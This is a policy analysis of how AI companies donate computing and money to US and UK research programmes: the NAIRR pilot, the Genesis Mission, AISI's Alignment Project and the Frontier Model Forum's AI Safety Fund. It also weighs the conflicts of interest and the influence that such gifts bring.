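Safety has become less prominent in the programme's priorities. At the launch, NSF put "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" first among the topics the pilot would support. The May 2024 call for proposals, reproduced in the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, had 13 focus areas, including "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy". By September 2025 there were six, and the closest to safety covered AI methods that enable scientific discovery and improve "interpretability, security and trust". Safety researchers can still apply under the newer wording. The change came after a new administration had taken office and revoked Biden's executive order, and nothing suggests that donors asked for it.

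Of the gifts with a stated value, only OpenAI's $1 million, less than 2% of the total, is reserved for safety and related questions. IBM also promised data sets and benchmarks for evaluating safety and trust, but gave no dollar figure. NAIRR is therefore mainly a programme for science and education that safety researchers can also use.

### The objection: a subsidy for the companies that dominate AI

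In October 2021, while the task force was at work, AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research institutes that study technology's effects on society, urged it to drop the idea of shared infrastructure. They argued that no institution independent of the large technology companies could build and run computing on the necessary scale in the short or medium term, so the government would have to license it from those companies. Public money intended to spread access would then pay to expand the companies' infrastructure.

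The institutes thought the dependence would go beyond hardware. Cloud companies also supply researchers' tools and working environments, which shape how people do AI research. Once public science relied on the companies, regulation and public pressure would do less to check their power. The institutes pointed out that Schmidt's commission had good reason to favour the proposal.

AI Now and Data & Society also disputed the premise that AI research means large models and large data sets. Legal scholars, historians, anthropologists and community groups had done important work on AI's harms with little computing power. The two organisations wanted the money to go to fields like these and to scholarships for underrepresented students.

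They supported the first part of their case by quoting Etchemendy, who had told *Science* that building a supercomputer centre would be a huge mistake because it would be obsolete within a few years, whereas commercial providers kept their equipment up to date. But four other Stanford authors, Daniel Ho, Jennifer King, Russell Wald and Christopher Wan, proposed using both in *Building a National AI Research Resource*, a white paper published the same month. The government would subsidise commercial cloud computing at first, since that was the quickest way to get researchers working, while paying for a trial of publicly owned machines to find out whether these could meet the need in the long run. The four expected ownership to be cheaper for steady use.

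The Stanford plan treats renting as a step towards public capacity. AI Now and Data & Society could accept every step of the plan and still object that governments tend to stop at renting, because once the rented service works, ministers and officials have less reason to spend hundreds of millions on a replacement, and the companies have a reason to argue against it.

### What the pilot's record shows

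At least at the pilot's scale, government could also supply the computing, contrary to the prediction that only the big companies could. The first 35 projects all ran on publicly funded systems. NSF supported 27 of the projects and the Department of Energy supported eight. By the end of March 2025, government agencies had supplied resources to 266 projects and industry to 172, with some projects in both groups, according to *Overview of NSF’s Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025).

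The public machines open to NAIRR users in September 2025 included 1,360 relatively recent chips, of the H100 generation, at five university centres. Running nonstop, these chips would supply nearly 12 million GPU-hours a year, compared with Voltage Park's one-time donation of one million. However, NAIRR users had to share them with other scientists.

The companies gave their services to the pilot instead of selling them, so the subsidy did not take the form that the institutes expected. But some public money still went to supporting the donated services. NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center a grant to support research groups on Nvidia's DGX Cloud, according to UC San Diego's *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research*. The center's staff tune the systems, monitor their performance and work out how best to run NAIRR projects on them. Researchers needed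 this help, but the grant also paid staff to become experts in a donor's product.

Other evidence supports the worry about dependence. The largest computing awards came from industry and the Department of Energy, Antypas reported, so a team with an especially demanding experiment was more likely to need a company. Nearly all the GPUs in the public machines are Nvidia's, and only a few systems ran on chips from Intel, Cerebras, SambaNova, Graphcore or Groq. Researchers using public machines therefore didn't need the cloud companies, but most still relied on Nvidia, which was also the pilot's largest donor by stated value.

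Donated credits can turn a recipient into a paying customer, as in one of the example proposals that Michael and Middelkoop show to applicants. The team runs a data portal with about a million users a month and wants to answer their questions with an OpenAI model. It asks for about $16,000 of model credits, enough for a year at OpenAI's published prices. After that, the portal must pay roughly $1,335 a month, switch to another model or withdraw the feature. The lock-in is fairly weak because the sum is small and competing models are easy to find, but users will be used to the service by then, and somebody will have to pay to keep it running.

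In the University of Michigan's work on AI models of molecules, donated and public computing power complemented each other. The researchers used a 40-GPU Nvidia cluster from their NAIRR allocation and 200,000 GPU-hours on Polaris, a public supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. The 40 donated GPUs would have had to run for nearly seven months to match the hours from Polaris.

The donated cloud services seem to have been temporary. By September 2025 NAIRR listed Nvidia's DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as "On Pause", and all three were still paused in January 2026. Projects had probably already claimed what the companies promised. NAIRR had warned in 2024 that it might remove resources once their donors' contributions were fully committed, and Nvidia's two years were nearly up. A change of terms or a lack of capacity could also explain the pause. Researchers who had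 built workflows on these platforms could not count on renewing their allocations.

Public computing capacity has meanwhile grown. NSF is spending about $457 million on a Leadership-Class Computing Facility run by the Texas Advanced Computing Center, roughly eight times the combined value of the gifts to NAIRR that have a stated price. The facility's first system, Vista, already provides 608 of the 1,360 newer chips, and NSF expects the full facility to open in the 2027 financial year. This growth is the strongest evidence that donations are a bridge to public capacity, but the evidence is incomplete because the facility serves all of science and engineering, and NSF would probably have built it without the pilot.

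By April 2025 researchers were using four-fifths of the partners' resources, according to Antypas, though this does not mean they had used up four-fifths of the stated value. In a summary of lessons from the first year, Antypas called the public-private model "VERY advantageous" because it offered a richer range of resources and expertise than public machines alone. NSF designed the model and had an interest in its success, but the AI model services and unusual chips on offer support the point about range.

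Neither public nor donated computing came close to meeting demand. Researchers had requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours by the first annual meeting. The public pool's H100-generation chips and roughly 900 A100s would take about five years to deliver that, even with no other users. Applicants can request any amount, so the figure may overstate what they needed. Still, by April 2025 NAIRR had approved about 350 of the more than 600 requests it had received.

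AI Now and Data & Society were right that the programme would mainly serve people who need computing power. It offers very little to a historian or a legal scholar. Their most serious charge was that reliance on the companies would weaken regulation. The programme's record cannot settle this, because counts of projects and GPU-hours do not measure how officials treat donors.

### From pilot to permanent programme

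By mid-2026, NSF's list still included every launch partner and had added Voltage Park, the chipmaker Groq and the synthetic data company Lexset, bringing the outside partners to 28. The number of agencies rose from 11 to 14 with the Food and Drug Administration, the Geological Survey and the Department of Education. However, the list is a poor guide to what a researcher can get, because it keeps commitments made during the pilot even after they have run out. It still includes the three companies whose clouds were on pause and the Department of Energy's offer of time on the retired Summit supercomputer.

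The pilot was due to expire in January 2026. It had outlived the executive order that created it, partly because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed the programme and asked it to keep building partnerships with industry. The CREATE AI Act, first introduced in 2023, would give NAIRR a permanent basis in law. In June 2025, NAIRR still lacked full authorisation and appropriations from Congress, according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025). IBM, a donor to the pilot that could become a supplier to its successor, said at the launch that it had endorsed the bill and lobbied for full funding of the resource.

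In September 2026, NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). The centre will run the application portal, coordinate the companies and agencies that supply resources, train users and take over suitable functions from the pilot.

The award covers staff and coordination but not infrastructure purchases, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. At $7 million a year, it is under 2% of the annual budget the task force proposed, although that budget also covered computing. The permanent programme will therefore depend on machines funded by other public budgets and on further company donations. NSF intends to continue its partnerships with "leading technology companies"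 and has announced no date for replacing donated machines with public ones.

In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme of state and regional AI infrastructure hubs, which will bring together local governments, universities, industry and philanthropy. Like the pilot, the hubs will probably combine public funds with company contributions.

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026) asks whether the permanent resource will reach researchers at institutions with less money, and whether they will know how to use it. The pilot supported people in all 50 states, but that does not show how the computing was divided between small colleges and universities that already had clusters. NSF's award for ACCESS, the separate system through which scientists in every field apply for time on its supercomputers, is also due to end in 2027. A programme of NAIRR's size could not have changed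 industry's lead in producing notable AI models. The paper notes that industry produced nearly 90% of them in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI found none from academia.

The administration has also shifted its attention towards AI for science. Ashley Atkins, the operations centre's deputy director, describes the centre as aligned with the Genesis Mission. Company pledges to that mission are about 40 times as large as those to the pilot.

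## The Genesis Mission: $2.4 billion in company pledges to US government science

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 and put it under the Department of Energy, which oversees 17 national laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. The aim is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, according to the department's *Genesis Mission*.

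Trump ordered the department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for "closed-loop" experiments, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI* (2025). In a closed loop, an AI model proposes an experiment, a laboratory, often robotic, runs it, and the model uses the result to choose the next experiment. By July 2026, more than 15 federal agencies were taking part.

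### How companies take part

Companies began by signing agreements with the department. By 18 December 2025, 24 organisations had signed, including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to PYMNTS's *24 Companies Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science*. At least some of these agreements committed the companies to very little. For example, Armada, which sells modular data centres, described its memorandum of understanding as a basis for exploring more specific agreements later.

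In February 2026 the department set up the Genesis Mission Consortium to bring the partners together. By July, according to the Department of Energy (2026), the consortium included the 17 laboratories, five nuclear weapons plants and sites, and 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropies, and the department was starting to bring in universities. Members offer resources and also look for research partners. *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026), a Department of Energy presentation from March, lists "strengthening collaborative responses to funding opportunities" among the consortium's purposes. A company can therefore donate computing through the same body that helps it find partners for a grant application.

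### What the eleven companies pledged

The White House announced the $2.4 billion at a science summit in Washington on 8 October 2026. IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026) gives the amounts for the five largest donors and names Amazon Web Services and the memory-chip maker Micron among the other six.

| Donor | Stated value | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion | 42% |
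| AMD | $500 million | 21% |
| OpenAI | $200 million | 8% |
| Anthropic | $150 million | 6% |
| Google | $150 million | 6% |
| The other six together | About $400 million | 17% |

The two chipmakers account for almost two-thirds of the total. The other six donors average about $67 million each.

Nvidia's pledge covers five years and Anthropic's three, according to Anthropic's *Partnerships*. Eastmoney's *Anthropic将向15个以上美国联邦机构开放Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic will give more than 15 agencies, including NASA and the National Institutes of Health, access to its Claude models. The company will also give Genesis projects Claude, its programming tool Claude Code and credits for running the models from their own software.

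As with the NAIRR pilot, the amount of computing pledged depends on the price used to value it. If all $2.4 billion went on H100 time, it would pay for about 18,600 chips running for five years at the late-November market rate, or about 5,000 at Google's list price. Both figures are too high, because part of the money will go on software, model access and quantum computing. For comparison, Nvidia and Oracle plan to put 100,000 newer chips into Solstice, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory.

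It is also unclear how much of the $2.4 billion was new in October. In July the department had announced more than $800 million in commitments from consortium members, including computing, model access, staff expertise and some direct funding. If the October total includes those commitments, about $1.6 billion was new; if not, the two rounds total about $3.2 billion.

The donors also received some public recognition. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin were among those who received the National Medal of Science at the same summit, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research*. But the administration still took action against one partner, Microsoft, which had signed one of the December agreements. Hours before the summit honoured Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, the administration alleged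 fraud and suspended the company from the programme through which employers sponsor foreign staff for permanent residency.

### Nvidia's $1 billion

Nvidia plans to spend its $1 billion on university research, quantum computing and support for cloud providers that serve the government. It has not disclosed how much each will get (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*). Huang called the whole sum an "investment", but how much of it is a gift depends on how Nvidia divides it among the three uses.

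The university research is the closest to a donation, although giving hardware would cost Nvidia much less than giving its value in cash. Nvidia has also invited scientists to collaborate with it on research using its computing. As with NAIRR's Deep Partnerships, this could give the company a say in what they study.

The quantum money could be a gift, an investment or both. A grant to a laboratory would be a gift, while Nvidia could later sell any shares it bought in a start-up. In 2025 Nvidia's venture arm bought stakes in three quantum computing companies, Quantinuum, PsiQuantum and QuEra. Nvidia also sells software and equipment for connecting quantum processors to its GPUs, so growth in the field helps its main business. On the day of Nvidia's pledge, the Department of Energy opened a $215 million competition to build quantum computers that can correct their own errors. A company backed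 by Nvidia might compete for that money.

Nvidia's support for cloud providers is the hardest part to describe as a donation to science, because most of them are its customers. Suppose Nvidia paid a provider $300 million and the provider spent $200 million of it on Nvidia hardware that it would not otherwise have bought. At its usual margins, Nvidia would recover $140 million to $150 million as gross profit, so its support would cost it about half the announced sum. If it received shares in return, it would also own part of the provider. Scientists could still benefit if the provider offered agencies more capacity or lower prices, but Nvidia's support does not guarantee either.

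Nvidia already has financial ties of this kind. It owns shares in CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips and is on the Department of Energy's list of Genesis partners. It is not known whether CoreWeave will receive any of the billion.

### Donors as grant partners and suppliers

In March 2026 the department invited research teams to compete for $293 million in funding across more than 20 areas of science and technology. Wilkinson reported that large teams had to include a private partner and that the department encouraged small teams to find one. In July the department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*), an acceptance rate below 6%. Companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and non-profits in the winning teams. In October the department chose 18 more projects and put the first-year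 total at 297, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026).

The partner rule gives companies some influence over the research agenda before any reviewer reads a proposal. A university group cannot apply for a large project unless a company wants to join. This disadvantages topics that no company expects to profit from or that might embarrass one. The department can reasonably answer that industry partners make it more likely that the results will be used.

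The number of companies in the winning teams is weak evidence that AI donors dominate the programme. The department's partners include the electricity company ComEd, the rare-earths miner MP Materials and GE Aerospace, and such firms are obvious participants in projects on power grids or critical minerals. The number of participants also does not show how the money was divided.

For several donors, though, giving and receiving clearly overlap:

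- IBM offered up to $50 million of access to quantum computers over five years, and the department chose it to lead one of the July projects, according to GovCon Wire.
- Nvidia is a partner in several of the larger projects announced in October, on subjects such as fusion and microelectronics. It is also helping to build Solstice and supports seven new systems at Argonne and Los Alamos national laboratories.
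- AMD, the second-largest donor, is the department's partner on Lux, an AI supercomputer at Oak Ridge.

None of this is evidence that a donation bought an award or a contract. Few companies can supply an advanced quantum computer or tens of thousands of AI chips, so the main donors would probably have been among the department's main suppliers anyway. The harder problem is that an official who judges such a company's bid may also be counting on its donation. The department could reduce this conflict by not counting donations when it scores bids and by having different staff handle bids and donations.

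On 27 October, 19 days after its pledge, Anthropic announced a 40% discount on Claude for all levels of US government. It made the agreement with the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies. *Anthropic gives US governments 40% off Claude in a new GSA deal* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an estimate that the deal would save the government $1 billion. If the whole saving comes from the discount, governments would pay $1.5 billion, ten times the value of the gift, for services with a list price of $2.5 billion. The deal expanded an earlier one, so it may have had nothing to do with Genesis. But agencies whose scientists have used Claude free for three years will be more likely to pay for it in the fourth, as the market-building explanation predicts.

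### Company pledges and federal money

In July, federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to the programme, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The company pledges are a little under half of that, but the two totals measure different things. The company total is the stated value of the pledges, not the amount the donors will spend. The agencies' total includes research awards, future funding opportunities, data sets and the use of research facilities. Some of this is new money for scientists, and some may be existing work under a new name.

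Converge Digest's *The Genesis Mission* noted when the programme began that Trump's order had not identified a budget or a source of funds. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* says the department paid for the first pieces of the platform out of its own appropriations, including money from the 2025 tax law. In December 2025, before companies had made most of their pledges, the department committed more than $320 million to AI models, robotics and automated laboratories.

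The two kinds of support also cover different things. Divided evenly among the 297 projects, the $293 million from the March call would come to just under $1 million each, though large teams will get much more than small ones. The $2.4 billion in pledges would come to about $8 million each in tools and credits, but a typical project will receive far less because the pledges have to serve more than 15 agencies. Even so, a shortage of staff could limit the programme well before a shortage of credits does.

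The government also depends less on the gifts than university researchers did at the start of the NAIRR pilot. The White House said in July that the national laboratories and other parts of government already had the data and computing power the mission required. Argonne runs AI models for scientists on its own machines as part of the programme's shared science cloud, according to ALCF's *Genesis Mission*. The laboratories lack the most capable closed models, which only their developers can supply. A credit for Claude or one of OpenAI's models may therefore add more to the programme than a credit for ordinary GPU time with a similar stated value.

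### How much of the programme concerns AI safety

Very little of the Genesis Mission concerns AI safety, judging by the 18 national challenges the White House set in July. The challenges include finding the causes of chronic disease, planning the electricity grid, designing new materials and analysing decades of space data. Three concern nuclear weapons, the materials for them or the tracing of nuclear material and explosions. None is about testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour, understanding how they work or keeping them under human control.

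The closest is a challenge on detecting biological threats and tracing their origin. This could help protect people if someone used AI to design a pathogen, but it would be just as useful against a natural outbreak. Individual projects may also produce methods that safety researchers can use. For example, a laboratory that lets an AI model run experiments needs ways to stop the model from doing something hazardous.

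Other parts of the programme are not safety research and could make AI more capable. The microelectronics challenge aims to develop more efficient chips for AI computing and other uses, and the autonomous laboratories will give AI systems more tasks to do without a person involved.

Counting all donated computing as support for AI safety would therefore be misleading. The US pledges and Nvidia's British pledge total $2.65 billion, of which only the British $250 million, about 9%, is meant for safety research. A company's pledge to the Genesis Mission may help cure diseases, but it is not evidence that the company takes the risks of its own models seriously.

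### The case for partnership and its critics

Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model* that "the government is not going to design the new biggest machines" and that government and industry have different strengths and need to cooperate quickly. Armada's chief executive, Dan Wright, similarly said that scientists should not have to wait half a decade for new facilities. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, who directs the mission, said in July that each new commitment added to its capabilities and sped up its work.

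The argument about expertise is sound, since the department has long relied on companies to design and build its supercomputers. But it paid them under contracts that set out what they had to deliver. The need for industry's machines is a reason to work with industry, but does not by itself favour donations over purchases. Donations cost the government less and may be faster, while contracts give it more control.

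Constantin's October report made the most specific criticism of the pledges, that nobody had explained how the companies would reserve computing for scientists. The donors also sell the same computing at commercial rates, so when machines are scarce, researchers with credits could have to wait behind paying customers. NAIRR's matching committee at least assigned each project to a particular resource. The Genesis companies could answer the criticism by promising a fixed number of GPU-hours by a fixed date.

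The Department of Energy has partly addressed the concern about dependence. In announcing the December agreements, it said that products developed for the mission would be "architecture-agnostic", meaning that they should not be tied to one maker's hardware (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*). If the department enforces this, a project could move from Nvidia's chips to AMD's without starting again. The promise helps less with closed models, because a team that has built and checked its methods around one model has to repeat much of the checking when it switches.

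Companies may also gain access to public assets. *White House Orders AI for Science*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the mission as a plan to share federal data and resources with leading AI companies. The July challenges draw on health and genetic records from the Million Veteran Program and on more than 150 petabytes of space data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The agencies can use such data without letting any company keep it or train a commercial model on it. If a company did get those rights, they could be worth more to it than the computing it gave.

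Other critics object to the science policy around the mission. Democrats say that the administration's talk of a "golden age" hides damage to American science (Riddle, 2026, *Trump officials herald a 'golden age' of science*). In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, published a report urging the government to direct more research money to individual scientists and AI-ready systems rather than universities. In November Gil disputed a related charge, that the department was diverting research funds to Genesis, in an interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). Laboratories that lose grants may be unable to use the free computing, which would reduce the value of the pledges. Kratsios presented the October package as an addition to science, saying it would "channel billions of dollars across our science ecosystem".

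### What had arrived by December 2026

Some company support reached scientists long before the October pledges. According to PYMNTS, Google began giving the national laboratories access to its AI tools on the day the department announced the first agreements. The department had also chosen its first-year projects, and Nvidia was already working with several of their teams.

The October figures are pledges for the next several years, and only two months had passed by early December. If Nvidia spread its support evenly over five years, it would have provided about $33 million by then, or 3% of its pledge. Anthropic, also providing support at an even rate, would have provided about $8 million of its $150 million. The real amounts could be higher or lower, since credits often go unused until projects have hired staff and prepared their data.

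## Two shared funds for safety research: the UK's Alignment Project and the industry's AI Safety Fund

AI companies pool resources with philanthropists and, in one case, governments in two shared funds for safety research. Both funds award cash grants and are far smaller than the Genesis Mission. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, runs the £27 million Alignment Project. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, runs the AI Safety Fund, which started with a little over $10 million.

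### From £15 million to £27 million

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million (about $20 million at the time). The first backers included Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

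This was a lot of money for a small field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared it with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. Open Philanthropy was the largest philanthropic funder of such work and the main funder of Transformer. ARIA, however, had already announced £59 million for a single programme, Safeguarded AI.

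The Alignment Project offers three kinds of support. Universities and non-profits can receive grants, normally of £50,000 to £1 million. Companies may instead get venture capital from private investors, who take shares in return. Researchers can also ask for computing power. AWS promised up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to the UK government, and Transformer reported that Anthropic would supply computing power too.

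In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project, along with Australia's AI safety institute and several philanthropic and venture funds, and its total funding rose to £27 million. The deputy prime minister, David Lammy, announced the new support at the end of an international AI summit in India, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

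### Sixty projects from more than 800 applications

The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101, and the project funded 60 across eight countries. About one application in eight reached the shortlist, and 59% of those won grants, so most of the selection happened at the first stage. A few countries may have supplied most of the applications, so the fall from 42 countries to eight need not mean bias.

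AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed one week between the deadline and the results of that first stage. Applicants could write about 1,200 words on the problem, the deliverables and the budget, so 800 applications might run to nearly a million words. AISI set the timetable before it knew how many people would apply, and may well have taken longer than a week.

Three of the winning projects give an idea of the range:

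- LawZero, a non-profit whose founder is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system it calls Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive or to pursue hidden aims.
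- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of rules and incentives to AI. Among other things, they are studying how designers could shape a system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. This could make it easier to predict what kind of model a training run will produce, and to steer the run towards a safer one.

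The economists probably need little computing power, but the Stanford team needs much more because it wants to test its method at a meaningful scale.

Grantees may spend the money on salaries, travel, software and computing, but not on lobbying, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). This ban blocks the most direct form of influence that Bertrand and colleagues looked for in *Hall of Mirrors*, though a grantee could still use other money to comment on a proposed AI rule. The project normally pays monthly in arrears, after a team reports on its milestones, so a small non-profit may need savings to get started.

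In February the government promised a second round for the summer. By August AISI was saying on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. The money may have run out. AISI now says it awarded the whole £27 million in the first round, to just over 60 projects (roughly £450,000 each), so a second round of that size would have needed new pledges.

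### How much comes from companies, and how much is computing

AISI and the government have put a figure on only two of the four companies' contributions.

| Company | Contribution | Stated value | Share of £27 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Money | £5.6 million | 21% |
| AWS | Cloud credits | Up to £5 million | Up to 19% |
| Anthropic | Computing | None given | Unknown |
| Microsoft | Unspecified support | None given | Unknown |

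If the £27 million includes the full AWS credits, OpenAI and AWS together account for 39% of it. If the credits are additional, the total is £32 million and the two companies account for a third. Counting contributions from Anthropic and Microsoft would raise either share by an unknown amount. OpenAI supplied nearly half of the £12 million that the fund added in February.

At most 19% of the fund is computing from AWS, plus whatever computing Anthropic supplies. Most of the fund is therefore probably money, whereas the companies in the NAIRR pilot gave almost entirely access and services. Some of the money will also pay for computing, since grantees can budget for it.

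At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own grant, £5 million is about $6.7 million. That would buy about 2.3 million H100 GPU-hours at the late-November market rate, but only about 610,000 at a list price like Google's. Divided among 60 projects, the lower figure is roughly 10,000 hours each, or eight chips running for about seven weeks. That is enough for a university group to run many experiments on small open-weight models, but not to train anything close to a leading commercial model. Nvidia's later pledge to British safety research has a stated value about 37 times that of the AWS credits.

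### Who sets the agenda and picks the projects

AISI wrote the research agenda around two questions: how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. *Our priority research areas* lists problems by discipline, from the most theoretical to the most experimental. It covers some fields in much more detail than others, which AISI attributes largely to its and its collaborators' earlier work. AISI also refers applicants to lists of problems from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research, but accepts proposals on other topics.

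The companies' ideas therefore influence the agenda to some extent. They would probably do so even without donations, because the developers do much of the field's research and outsiders read it.

A board of seven expert advisers will "guide the direction and research focus" of the project, according to AISI. Most are academics, but Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, was also on OpenAI's board of directors when the project launched, as Transformer reported. AISI and the government list only Kolter's university post.

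Kolter sits on the advisory board, which guides the fund's direction. A separate selection board makes the funding decisions, so his seat does not give OpenAI a vote on grants. He became an adviser almost seven months before OpenAI announced its contribution, so OpenAI probably did not get the seat in return for the money.

But a company director has a duty to the company, and an adviser can influence a fund's research questions without seeing any applications. The connection may also have helped OpenAI learn about the fund and decide to support it. None of this is a reason to exclude Kolter, since a small field would lose many of its best advisers if it barred everyone with ties to a company. AISI could easily have listed both posts, though, and let readers judge for themselves.

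Bengio sits on the advisory board, and his organisation, LawZero, received funding. This is a closer link between an adviser and a grant, but it doesn't involve a company. AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest throughout the assessment, and there is no sign that Bengio took part in the decision.

AISI's "research sponsors", experts who each look after particular proposals, first judge applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team. They then help shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets over several weeks. Because the sponsors might become advocates for those applicants, AISI keeps them off the panel that assesses the final proposals. The panel makes recommendations to the selection board.

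The companies could influence which projects are funded near the end of this process. AISI's guidance allows each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions, though the clarification document mentions only "certain funders". A company that scored applications could steer its own contribution towards projects it liked, but only among proposals that had already reached the final stage.

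Funders seem to pay for particular projects instead of pooling all their money. Two projects at Amii, a Canadian AI institute, were funded by a research programme run by CIFAR, another Canadian member of the coalition (Amii, 2026). If OpenAI or Microsoft did the same, they could support the topics that interested them and leave the rest to public funders. Outsiders would need to know who paid for each grant to tell whether this is happening.

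The funder can also affect what happens to the results. Grantees own their inventions but give the Alignment Project a free, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others, which might include the donors. Limits on publication depend on the funding source and the type of project, and AISI advised applicants to ask the funder about any requirements before releasing results. AISI expected more complications with venture capital than with ordinary grants.

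### OpenAI's grant and its reasons

OpenAI gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million). Renaissance Philanthropy, another member of the coalition, is helping to administer the grant, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. OpenAI says the money does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of vetted projects the fund can support.

The dates fit this account. Full proposals were due in October 2025, four months before OpenAI announced the grant, so applicants could hardly have written them to please OpenAI. It is unclear who decided which of the vetted projects the extra money would pay for. The existing process lets funders score applications, so OpenAI could have expressed a preference without any change to the process. An intermediary like Renaissance Philanthropy protects grantees from a donor's wishes only if the donor has no say in where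 the intermediary sends the money. OpenAI describes Renaissance Philanthropy's role only as support with administration.

OpenAI's main argument for funding outsiders is that they can do different work from its own researchers. Its researchers have the most capable models and a great deal of computing power, so they concentrate on methods that need both. OpenAI says the large developers have no particular advantage in many other kinds of research, such as work in complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. It also wants independent teams to test different assumptions and pursue ideas that do not fit any one company's plans.

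OpenAI's second argument is that some "uncorrelated work" outside the companies would serve as insurance. Today's alignment methods may stop working as AI systems become more capable, or a breakthrough may change the problem. If every group had followed the same approach, they would all fail together. OpenAI chose AISI because the institute already had a grant process, a coalition of funders and a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals.

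These are good reasons, and OpenAI's choice to give money instead of credits for its own models suggests a real interest in the results. The first round also supported unusual ideas, such as Scientist AI, which aims for a checker with minimal agency while OpenAI and its competitors are building systems that act more and more independently.

The division of labour also suits OpenAI. If outsiders mostly do theory, the company's own staff remain the main people who study its most capable models from the inside. Outside teams would need access to examine those models, which a cash grant does not provide. OpenAI also had other reasons to want the British government's goodwill. In July 2025 it had signed an agreement with the government on AI security, infrastructure and the use of AI in public services, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025).

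None of this shows which motive mattered most. The sum was modest for OpenAI, whose pledge to the Genesis Mission has a stated value about 27 times as large.

### The industry's own fund

The AI Safety Fund is older and smaller. The Frontier Model Forum's founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) backed it from October 2023, along with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* gives the total as more than $10 million but does not separate corporate from philanthropic contributions, so the corporate share is unknown.

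An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first and made the first awards in April 2024. The Forum described Meridian as administering the fund "independently" in *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then.

The last open call closed in January 2025, but the Forum did not name the second set of grant recipients until that December, in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The change of administrator may explain part of the delay. Eleven organisations shared more than $5 million, and the Forum says it chose them from more than 100 proposals.

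The Forum plans to spend the rest of the fund on narrowly defined projects that address urgent bottlenecks. After two rounds of grants, probably less than $5 million is left, unless the donors have added more. The Forum has not announced another open call.

### Control, transparency and topics compared

The companies have more control over the AI Safety Fund than over the Alignment Project. Their association manages the AI Safety Fund and will presumably choose its remaining projects. A government institute leads the Alignment Project, public funders and philanthropists support it alongside the companies, and people other than the donors assess the proposals. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences support both funds, so a researcher who upset one of them might worry about losing two sources of money.

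Meridian's closure widened the difference in control. When an outside administrator ran the AI Safety Fund, a company that disliked a proposal would have had to persuade someone with a reputation for independence to protect. Now the administrator works for the donors. The Forum may still use outside reviewers and follow their advice, but it says only that it chose the December grantees through a "rigorous review process". At least the call for those proposals went out while Meridian still ran the fund.

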